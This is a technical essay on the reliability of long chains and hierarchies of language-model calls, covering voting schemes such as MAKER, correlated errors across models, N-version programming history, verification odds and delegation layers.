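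Consider any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with w votes against it. It has w + k right votes, so its probability is p^(w+k)(1−p)^w. Exchanging right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w(1−p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second. Every sequence has exactly one such counterpart, so the right answer wins with odds of (p/(1−p))^k to 1, or probability

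1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting all s steps right is this probability raised to the power s. The table uses p = 0.99 and s = 1,000,000.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Chance that all steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 4.08 |
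| 5 | 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.99% | 5.10 |

To finish the whole task with probability t, k must be at least about

ln(s/(−ln t)) / ln(p/(1−p)),

which grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, raising k by one allows a task 99 times as long at the same risk. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s log s, like the number of gates in von Neumann's multiplexing. But his three-input majority gates stop working at an error rate of 16.7%, while MAKER's rule works for any error rate below 50%, because the program that counts the votes does not err.

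The steps also have to be small. If each call made m moves, samples would count as votes for the same answer only if they agreed on all m moves. For a given k, the cost in Meyerson and colleagues' formula would then rise by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models erred on single moves. They then calculated the lead and the cost needed for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. The table gives their figures for six of the models.

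| Model | Error per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because the service that ran the cheaper gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. At an error rate of 0.22%, a million-step run without voting would contain about 2,300 wrong moves. With voting at k = 3, the formula gives a 98.9% chance of no wrong moves.

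The run made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Nearly all steps needed only the first few votes, but a few needed more than five, and step 10,241 needed 18. At that step, some samples misread a peg's list of disks, which runs from bottom to top. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two groups of samples made this illegal move but wrote disk 13 at opposite ends of the list, so MAKER counted their answers as different and split the votes for it.

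If every step had an error rate of 0.22%, a race of 18 votes would be almost impossible, so this step must have been much harder than the rest. Such steps can account for most of the risk. If each sample has a probability p = 0.6 of being correct on one step, voting until an answer leads by three picks the wrong answer 23% of the time. With the same rule, the chance of any failure across a million steps with the 0.22% error rate is about 1%. If p is below 0.5 and the wrong samples agree, requiring a larger lead k makes failure more likely.

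Red-flagging, which discards long or badly formatted answers, helped most with steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues would have expected at most one or two such steps if errors were independent. They found many more when they allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when they discarded those answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much.

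In an earlier check, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common, which suggested that errors were independent. But each run would have had only about 22 errors, so the check could have detected only a strong tendency to fail on the same steps.

### What the demonstration assumed

The prompt supplied the method for solving the puzzle and everything needed to find the one right answer at each step. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes MAKER as executing a known plan. A short program could also solve the puzzle without errors. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they aimed to test how long a chain of model calls can run, not to find a solution.

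*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a theory in which repeated checks reduce errors to a floor near zero. It describes the match as structural because its theorems concern checks that never certify a wrong answer, and a vote can certify one.

It is unclear whether MAKER would work without these three features, and the closest published tests keep at least some of them. Meyerson and colleagues tested a more general version on multiplication, where model calls also proposed ways to split each problem and voted on the proposals. It solved all of the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This test relaxes the first feature, since the prompt did not supply the split, but every multiplication still has one right answer.

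*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used voting to compute MD5, a standard function that scrambles data in a fixed series of steps. One model, the driver, carried the intermediate values through 196 calls. Other model calls did the arithmetic and voted in groups of three, which protected the calculations but not the values the driver carried between them. When a run failed, the driver had usually passed on a wrong value, and correcting all the arithmetic did not make the run succeed.

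*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to ordinary problem-solving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given chains of 16 maths problems in which later problems used earlier answers, and it was not told how to solve them. The model got every answer right in all 70 chains when it took one problem at a time and a check accepted or rejected each answer, and in 64 when one call handled a whole chain. This supports splitting work into small steps, though the test used checks instead of votes and the chains were short.

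Some tasks may not divide into suitable steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that its guarantees may not apply to open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks, or tasks with no standard for judging a single step.

### How many samples any voting method needs

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general limit for agent harnesses, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls. They consider n dependent steps and let γ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. The harness may take as many samples as it likes at each step, but nothing tells it whether an answer is right, and it cannot go back. They construct a task on which any such method, if it is to fail with probability at most δ, needs on average at least

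(n/(4γ²)) × ln(n/(8δ))

calls, for γ up to 1/2 and δ up to 1/4. A simple vote for the commonest answer needs a number of calls of the same order if the number of possible wrong answers is limited.

If the right answer has probability 55% and the only wrong one 45%, γ is 0.1. For a million steps and a 1% risk of failure, the bound is then about 410 calls per step. MAKER's rule would need a lead of 92 votes and about 920 calls per step, so no other way of counting votes could cut the number of calls by much more than half on such a task. Halving γ quadruples the bound.

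Feedback on answers helps much more than a better way of counting votes. With a perfect check, the harness could retry until an answer passed, which would take an average of 1.8 calls and 1.8 checks per step. Imperfect checks also help if they accept right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones cuts the odds that an accepted answer is wrong to a ninth. Passing the check a second time cuts those odds to a ninth again, provided the checks err independently.

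These calculations treat samples at a given step as independent. Many also assume the same error rate at every step, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from step to step on a chain of arithmetic operations, as gpt-4.1-mini's had in MAKER.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues at the AI company Lyzr apply step-level voting to business tasks such as processing financial documents. Their Six Sigma Agent divides a task into small actions and gives each to several different models. It groups the answers by meaning, chooses the answer from the largest group, and requests more answers if the vote is close.

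With a 5% error rate per answer, they calculate that a majority of five reduces errors to 0.11%. They say that expanding close votes to as many as 13 answers reduces errors to 3.4 per million, the "six sigma" standard from manufacturing. Their reported 14,700-fold improvement in reliability over a single agent is the ratio of 5% to 3.4 per million. Confirming the lower figure directly would take millions of checked actions.

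The calculation for five votes assumes that errors are independent. Patel and colleagues justify this by using different random seeds and temperatures, and separately analyse correlated errors. But a new seed does not correct a misleading prompt. If 0.1% of actions mislead most of the models in the same way, the error rate cannot fall much below 0.1%, which is about 300 times the target. Patel and colleagues also assume that when models err, they rarely give the same wrong answer, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

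The design borrows from Byzantine agreement protocols but uses 2f+1 participants, rather than 3f+1, to cope with f faulty ones. Patel and colleagues justify this by arguing that model errors resemble crashes more than deliberate lies. The comparison is loose, because an erring model gives a wrong answer rather than no answer, as a crashed machine would. A better reason why 2f+1 is enough is that a trusted program collects all the answers, so f wrong ones cannot outvote f+1 right ones, as long as the program recognises the right ones as equivalent.

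### Why free-form answers are hard to vote on

MAKER's program could compare answers character by character. If five models summarise a contract, their summaries will probably all be worded differently, so this comparison would give each summary one vote.

The Six Sigma Agent avoids this problem by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping answers whose numbers are close. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge which answers are equivalent. Either method can separate two right answers or group a right answer with a wrong one, for instance when two summaries differ only in one date. These errors make the vote counter unreliable again, and adding more votes does not remove them.

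*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) avoids matching answers. Each model is first prompted to extract its final answer without the explanation. It then sees a numbered list of all the models' answers and replies with the number of the best one. These votes are easy to count, but they cannot help if every answer on the list is wrong. And if the question is what a client meant by a vague request, a majority shows only which interpretation most of the models chose.

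Majority voting on whether a long answer is correct can also fail because most reviews may miss an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found it almost useless for checking mathematical proofs. If each review has a 30% chance of spotting a particular mistake, a majority of eleven reviews will spot it only 8% of the time, but at least one will spot it 98% of the time. The paper's method therefore rejects a proof if any review finds an error, which works because the models tested rarely raised false alarms.

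A majority vote can do worse than a single check. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores for checking mathematical reasoning from 76% to 32%. The paper's explanation is that voting reinforces a wrong rule of thumb if the model applies it consistently. If the score is the share of correct judgements, voting alone cannot explain the whole drop. A vote over many samples gets a question wrong only if at least half of the samples are wrong. With 24% of samples wrong overall, that can happen on at most 48% of the questions, so the vote should be right on at least 52%.

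## Shared errors and the limit they set on voting

Samples from one language model, and even from different models, often err together because their errors share a cause. Such common-cause errors can keep a panel's error rate above some minimum, no matter how many voters are added.

### A floor under the majority's error

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, puts everything that the voters have in common on a question into one variable, S. For a given S, the voters err independently, and each is right with probability p(S). By Condorcet's argument, the majority of a very large panel is then almost always right where p(S) is above 1/2 and almost always wrong where it is below. Over all questions, therefore,

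P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < 1/2),

provided that p(S) is never exactly 1/2.

Suppose each voter is right 80% of the time on 90% of questions, but only 30% of the time on the other 10%. A single voter errs 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%, or 25% of the time. A very large panel gets the easier questions right and the hard ones wrong, so its error rate approaches 10%. The table compares this panel with one whose members also err 25% of the time, but independently.

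| Voters | Error if voters err independently | Error with 10% hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| 101 | below 0.0001% | 10.0% |

Shared difficulty does not always put a floor under the panel's error. If voters were right 55% of the time on the hard questions, the error would still tend to zero as voters are added, although reducing it to 2% on those questions would take about 400 voters.

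A floor on the error rate also limits how long a computation can be. If most samples give the same wrong answer at one step in a million, a run as long as MAKER's fails about 63% of the time, however many votes each step gets.

Sometimes a cleverer count could avoid the floor. In the example, if the questions are yes-or-no, the winning answer gets about 80% of a large panel's votes on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. Someone who knew this could reverse every 70% result. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, analyse a model in which this is impossible because difficulty varies smoothly. Each voter has a hidden, normally distributed score and errs if it falls below a cutoff. Part of the score is common to all voters, and that part's share of the variance is the latent correlation ρ. The error of an unlimited panel is then

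Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is a single voter's accuracy and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no way of combining the votes does better. At p = 80% and ρ = 0.6, the floor is 13.9%, compared with 20% for one voter. The floor is above zero for every positive ρ because a normal distribution always includes some questions hard enough to mislead most voters. Real questions need not follow it.

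### The effective number of voters

A common summary of correlation is the effective number of voters,

n/(1+(n−1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between two voters' errors. In terms of S, it is the variance of p(S) divided by p(1−p), where p is a voter's average accuracy. In the example above γ is 0.12, so eleven voters count as five, and no panel counts as more than 1/γ, or 8.3.

Aksu derives the formula by matching variances. It gives the number of independent voters whose share of right votes would fluctuate as much as the panel's, not the panel's error rate. Suppose instead that voters are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 75% and γ is still 0.12, so for every n the effective number is the same as in the first example. But p(S) is now always above 1/2, so the error tends to zero as n grows. With 101 voters it is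 about 1%, compared with 10% in the first example.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson published a large test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

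Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

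Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. The last column of the table is calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if failures were independent |
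|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | practically 0 |

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that the angle between three points on a line can be 0 or 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so shared teaching is an unlikely explanation.

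Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process and that stricter development rules would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. One UCLA study had reported very few identical faults, but it had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which different faults can also cause. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, again found that programs did not fail independently. A better process may still reduce shared faults, as the critics claimed, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment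 that supported this.

According to their reply, voting still cut the average failure rate from 0.07% for one program to 0.004% for a majority of three. With independent failures, it would have been about 0.0001%. The gap matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability such systems require.

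### Why separate work does not make failures independent

David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee had explained in 1985 how programs can fail together even if their authors work independently. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. The input x corresponds to S here.

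In the experiment, a randomly chosen program failed on 0.07% of inputs. When one program failed on an input, a second randomly chosen program also failed on it about 1.8% of the time. The correlation γ was therefore only about 0.018, so three programs count as 2.9 effective voters. Yet a majority of three failed more than 30 times as often as it would have if failures were independent. When components are already reliable, even a tiny correlation can account for nearly all of the remaining errors.

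### How often every language model is wrong

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with this. But models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The tendency was stronger for models with the same developer or architecture, and also for more accurate models, which make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them.

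Some measures exaggerate how far models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which raises the correlation. Two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even though their only shared fault would be that their forecasts were uninformative.

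Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measures the fraction β of problems that every model in a pool gets wrong. Any method that has to pick one of the models' answers, including every kind of vote, can be right at most 1−β of the time. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 problems, so β was 5.2%.

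A model with one shared factor, fitted to the average correlation between pairs, predicts only 2.1%. Fitting each pair's correlation separately raises the prediction to 2.3%. The one-factor prediction is accurate for pools of two models but increasingly too low as the pool grows.

Statistics about pairs of models cannot determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them err independently. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. The first happens if the number of wrong models is always odd and the second if it is always even, with the four possible patterns equally common in each case.

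Chen attributes the excess to problems that every model in the pool fails. With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of these problems may reflect mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would mark every model wrong.

The format of the questions also affects β. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model missed. In a large pool, some model will nearly always guess the right option, so a low β on multiple-choice questions does not show that any model knew the answer.

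### A majority that lost to its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help holds only in comparison with the best models. The average model scored about 75%, and a vote among 15 independent models with that accuracy would have scored about 98%, so shared errors removed most of the possible gain. An equal vote also lets many weaker models overrule a few strong ones. Chen found the same when he formed every possible trio from 15 models. On a harder set of questions, a trio's majority scored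 on average 10 percentage points below its best member.

At least one model chose the right option on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless take the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answers.

### Correlation and the best voting threshold

A committee voting on proposals can require unanimity instead of a simple majority, which blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones. Suppose each of five reviewers approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. If they err independently, unanimity lets through 33% of the good proposals and 0.1% of the bad. With a latent correlation of 0.6, it lets through about 55% of the good and 5% of the bad. Correlation thus makes a strict rule block fewer bad proposals but also fewer good ones, and it can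 change the best number of approvals to require.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured these correlations using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct, and whether an answer was true. Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote of three such samples was hardly better than one sample. Between open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. If each voter is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited panel would retain between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error, depending on where the correlation falls within the range measured between families.

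Li and Hai used half of the test items to choose a threshold for each committee and the other half to measure the loss, which is the sum of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, weighted by severity. The average loss was 60.3 with a simple majority, 52.5 with the best threshold for independent voters, and 50.8 with a threshold that allowed for correlation. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering how serious each kind of error is. Allowing for correlation changed the threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss only a little further.

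They also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. This can happen if the voters' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, because unanimity may then mean that everyone has misjudged a bad proposal.

### What makes errors less alike

Using different models instead of repeated samples lowers the correlation between errors, but the measured gains are small. Chen compared three samples of the best model with three different models of similar quality. The correlation was 0.80 for the samples and 0.42 for the different models, and the mixed panel scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. In a comparison on mathematics, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

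Changing the developer seems to matter less. On Chen's harder set of questions, the average correlation was 0.40 within a family of models and 0.38 between families. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on bad cases after allowing for task and ability. Neither study varied only the training data, so they do not show how much separate data would help.

A designer can also choose panel members for the information they add. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is best when errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions may be more useful. Their selection method, which accounts for correlation, beat picking by accuracy on three datasets.

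Tools can remove a shared cause of error. In the Colombian test, the models had no internet access, and several of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Looking up these sources might have let the models answer correctly, but adding more votes could not supply the missing information.

Checks can share errors just as votes can. Aksu points out that when several checks read the same evidence, those after the first add little. A proof checker or a program's actual output gives evidence that another model's opinion does not. Test writers can also overlook the same cases as the programmers. Knight and Leveson cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures.

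Voting remains useful where errors are mostly random slips and the voters are about equally good. Redundancy can also help when a system has a safe response to disagreement. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its wing flaps and slats and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much for too long. The aircraft would then land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways switched signals to red when its two programs disagreed. Comparing two programs misses an error only if both produce nearly the same wrong output at the same time.

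## Layers of AI agents: when errors grow and when they are corrected

When AI agents pass parts of a task down to other agents, each level of the hierarchy is a delegation layer. Like a noisy circuit, a deep hierarchy needs something to remove errors along the way, which could be redundant copies or checks.

### An instruction passed down 20 layers

The error rates in this example are invented. An instruction has two possible readings, one right and one wrong. Each manager passes on the reading it received, but has a 5% chance of switching to the other by mistake. In a single chain of 20 managers, the last one has the wrong reading 44% of the time.

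Suppose each layer contains many managers, and each takes the majority reading of three superiors, then has a 5% chance of making its own error. This is von Neumann's majority map, which keeps errors from building up as long as the error rate is below 16.7%. A manager's chance of having the wrong reading therefore settles near 5.9%, however many layers there are.

Managers that run on the same model may also misread an instruction together. Suppose each layer has a 1% chance that all its managers switch to the other reading at once.

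| Layers | Last manager in a single chain is wrong | Manager with three superiors is wrong | Majority of the layer is wrong, with shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 44% | 5.9% | 17% |
| 100 | 50% | 5.9% | 43% |

Once the agents in a layer share a misreading, later layers preserve it as faithfully as they would have preserved the original instruction. Adding agents to each layer does not help, because extra voters cannot remove an error they all share. To keep the risk over 20 layers below 1%, the chance of a shared misreading has to be below about 0.05% per layer. In this example, voting easily handles independent errors at a rate a hundred times higher.

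### Different subtasks provide no redundancy

Few organisations have three superiors give each worker the same instruction. Usually one agent splits a job into parts and gives each part to a different subordinate. Since each part is done only once, a majority vote cannot correct errors, and in the strictest case the result is right only if every part is right.

Aksu calculates what happens in such a tree if nobody checks anything. An agent at the bottom is right with probability p, and an agent that receives b correct results combines them correctly with probability c. The reliability of a tree with d layers above the bottom is then

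r(d) = c × r(d−1)^b, with r(0) = p.

If b is 3 and every agent is right 95% of the time, the chance that no agent in the tree errs is 81% at depth 1 (4 agents), 51% at depth 2 (13 agents), 13% at depth 3 (40 agents) and 0.2% at depth 4 (121 agents). Branching preserves information in a broadcast because every branch carries the same bit, but here each branch adds another way to fail.

### How many findings reach the top

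Many tasks can tolerate a missing part, so Rong He asks in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a preprint from September 2026, how many findings reach the top of the hierarchy. A finding might be a retrieved fact or a test result. Agents at the bottom discover N findings, and an agent that receives b items keeps each one in its summary with probability r(b). The yield is the expected number of findings that reach the top.

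On average, a summary contains b·r(b) of the items its author received. If this product is 1, every tree yields one finding, whatever its size or shape. With a fixed number of branches, the yield grows with depth if the product is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. He compares this with Evans and Schulman's condition for noisy circuits, in which the number of inputs to a gate times the fraction of information each passes on equals 1.

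The resemblance is limited, as the preprint acknowledges, because a gate's inputs can be redundant copies, while an agent's subordinates do different work. A given finding survives k layers with probability r(b)^k, which tends to zero as k grows unless agents keep every finding. The critical point therefore separates trees whose reports fill up from trees whose reports empty out, and is not an error rate below which a hierarchy can be made reliable.

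To get a formula for the yield, He assumes that r(b) = C·b^(−δ). C is the chance that a lone item survives one summary, and δ measures how quickly crowding reduces that chance. In a tree with k layers of summaries, N = b^k, so the summaries alone give a yield of (b·r(b))^k = C^k N^(1−δ). There are also k−1 steps at which one agent briefs another, and each brief produces the intended work with probability μ. The result is

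yield = C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ).

The last factor does not depend on the number of layers. Smaller batches lose less at each summary, but over all the layers these losses multiply to the same total. Each extra layer reduces the yield by a further factor of Cμ, so a single agent that reads everything has the highest yield. This conclusion depends on the assumed form of r(b). If agents kept nearly everything in small batches and lost much more in large ones, a hierarchy could do better.

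According to the preprint, layers are useful because the top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so an error that enters it stays there. With k layers, the top agent reads only N^(1/k) items. The table applies the preprint's estimates (C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34) to 1,000 findings, with an assumed 2% chance that each item the top agent reads is wrong.

| Layers of summaries | Findings that reach the top | Items the top agent reads | Chance that none of these items is wrong | Yield times this chance |
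|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 29 | 32 | 53% | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 82% | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 89% | 8 |

By this measure, two layers are best for 1,000 findings, and only nine for 10^16. But the calculation treats a summary of 32 findings as no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If one wrong finding made the whole summary wrong, 47% of the summaries in the two-layer case would be wrong, and the advantage of adding layers would disappear. Ending a lower agent removes its error only if something keeps that error out of the report.

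### Where the three constants come from

He estimated δ from the logs of 600 runs of a research agent that searches the web and opens some of the pages it finds. For each of 98,768 pages, he recorded how many others the agent had already found and whether it ever opened this one. He compared only pages that the agent had a similar number of chances to open. Among pages found with 6 to 12 chances left, the agent opened 11% of those found after 5 to 15 others, but only 3% of those found after more than 250 others. The fit gives δ = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.38). Counting pages cited in the final answer, rather than pages opened, gives 0.40.

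The value of C comes from 550 searches in the same logs that returned exactly one result. The agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57.1% of the time.

The data for μ come from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The estimate of μ uses handoff counts from 1,012 labelled runs to measure how much each extra handoff raises the chance of misalignment. After allowing for each system's baseline, about one brief in 16 goes wrong, so μ is 0.939.

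These numbers are rough. The method counts an ignored page as a loss even if the page was irrelevant. The figure for C describes an agent reading a search result, but the formula applies it to managers reading reports. In batches of 5 to 41 results, the agent mentioned about a third regardless of batch size, which does not fit the value of δ. The estimate of μ depends mostly on one software framework. The preprint's sole author acknowledges these problems and has released the code, but nobody seems to have replicated the work yet.

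### Checks in place of copies

A check can remove errors without a second team doing the same work. Aksu describes a check by two numbers: β, the probability that it accepts a right answer, and α, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose an answer is right with probability p before the check. Right answers that pass then make up pβ of all cases, and wrong answers that pass make up (1−p)α. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

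odds after the check = odds before × β/α.

This is the verification odds law, and β/α is the check's likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, passing the check says nothing about the answer. If it is above 1, enough independent checks can bring the error as low as the designer likes. (A check with a ratio below 1 is useful too, once the designer swaps its verdicts.)

In Aksu's example, an agent is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The agent tries again until an answer passes every check. Five checks bring the error rate below 0.1%, using a few dozen calls in total. A majority vote would need around 1,000 samples to reach the same error rate.

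These figures assume that the checks err independently. In the last column of the table, their errors are correlated. Each check still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, but 5% of wrong answers are now certain to pass every check.

| Checks passed | Right answers among those accepted, independent checks | Right answers among those accepted, 5% of wrong answers fool every check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
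| 1 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.9% |

Adding more checks after the third makes the result worse, because each one rejects another 20% of the right answers, while some wrong answers pass every check.

Aksu extends the odds law to a hierarchy of agents. If each of N agents is checked until its own step is wrong with probability at most η, the final answer is wrong with probability at most Nη. With 121 agents and a target of 1%, η has to be about 0.008%, which takes seven of the checks described above for each agent. The number of checks per agent grows only as the logarithm of N, much like the size of von Neumann's bundles. However, imperfect checks also force agents to redo rejected work.

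This is a threshold theorem for delegation, and it applies even when all the subtasks are different. Any likelihood ratio above 1 is enough because the theorem assumes that the rule for combining the verdicts never fails, and a simple program can meet that assumption. The harder requirement is that every layer has fresh, independent checks whose quality does not decline as the hierarchy grows. That requirement is easier to meet for code with good tests than for a strategy memo that only another language model can judge.

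### Checks that can fail to answer

The result of a check on one part of a task can also help settle other parts. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* models a task as many small claims, each either right or wrong, with checks that each test a group of claims together. Suppose a check covers three steps of a proof. If it passes, all three steps are right. If it fails and other agents have already confirmed two of the steps, the third must be wrong. But if two steps are still unconfirmed, the failure does not show which is wrong.

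The paper tracks how the share of unsettled claims changes from one round of messages to the next, a method called density evolution. Its simplest case uses parity checks, as in the codes behind Taylor's memories. Suppose that each claim appears in j checks, each check covers k claims, and agents initially give no answer on a fraction a of the claims. If no check or message fails, the share x of unsettled messages becomes

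a × (1 − (1−x)^(k−1))^(j−1)

in the next round. A check can settle a claim only if it already knows the other k−1. A message therefore stays unsettled if the claim's own agent gave no answer and none of the j−1 other checks can supply one. With j = 3 and k = 6, the threshold is about 43%. If agents are silent on 40% of the claims, the messages eventually settle almost all of them. At 45%, about 32% of the claims are never settled.

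For general checks, the paper proves that the rates at which agents abstain, checks return nothing and messages get lost affect recovery separately, so a designer cannot combine them into a single noise level. In small networks, some clusters of claims can also stay unsettled however many rounds the agents run, but extra checks across these clusters can settle them.

In all these failures, a component produces no answer. The theory's checks never approve a wrong claim, so their likelihood ratio, in Aksu's terms, is infinite. This assumption fits a program that verifies formal proofs, but the theory does not cover confident mistakes by language models or failures with a shared cause.

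### When a handoff is worth its cost

Delegation can also help because agents make more mistakes as their context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A single agent carries everything it has read so far, so its error rate rises from step to step. A fresh agent starts with a short summary, but the summary may leave out something important. Splitting the task helps when clearing the context avoids more total loss than the handoffs cause.

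In their illustrative example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Its error rate starts at about 1% and reaches 19% by the hundredth transaction. Each handoff between agents fails about 2% of the time. With these figures, a single agent completes 20 transactions without error 57% of the time, and a relay of agents, each handling five transactions, does so 71% of the time. For 100 transactions, the single agent succeeds about 0.002% of the time and the relay 16%.

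The relay is much better, but its chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the task. Handoffs stop the error rate per step from rising indefinitely, but they do not correct earlier errors. Tasks of unlimited length would still require checks or votes.

Anchan and Sen also compare several parallel attempts with one agent that thinks for longer. If an attempt fails with probability ε and a fraction ρ of those failures affect every attempt, adding attempts cannot reduce the error rate below ρε. With enough attempts, the parallel method is more reliable if ρε is lower than the error rate that remains however long the single agent thinks.

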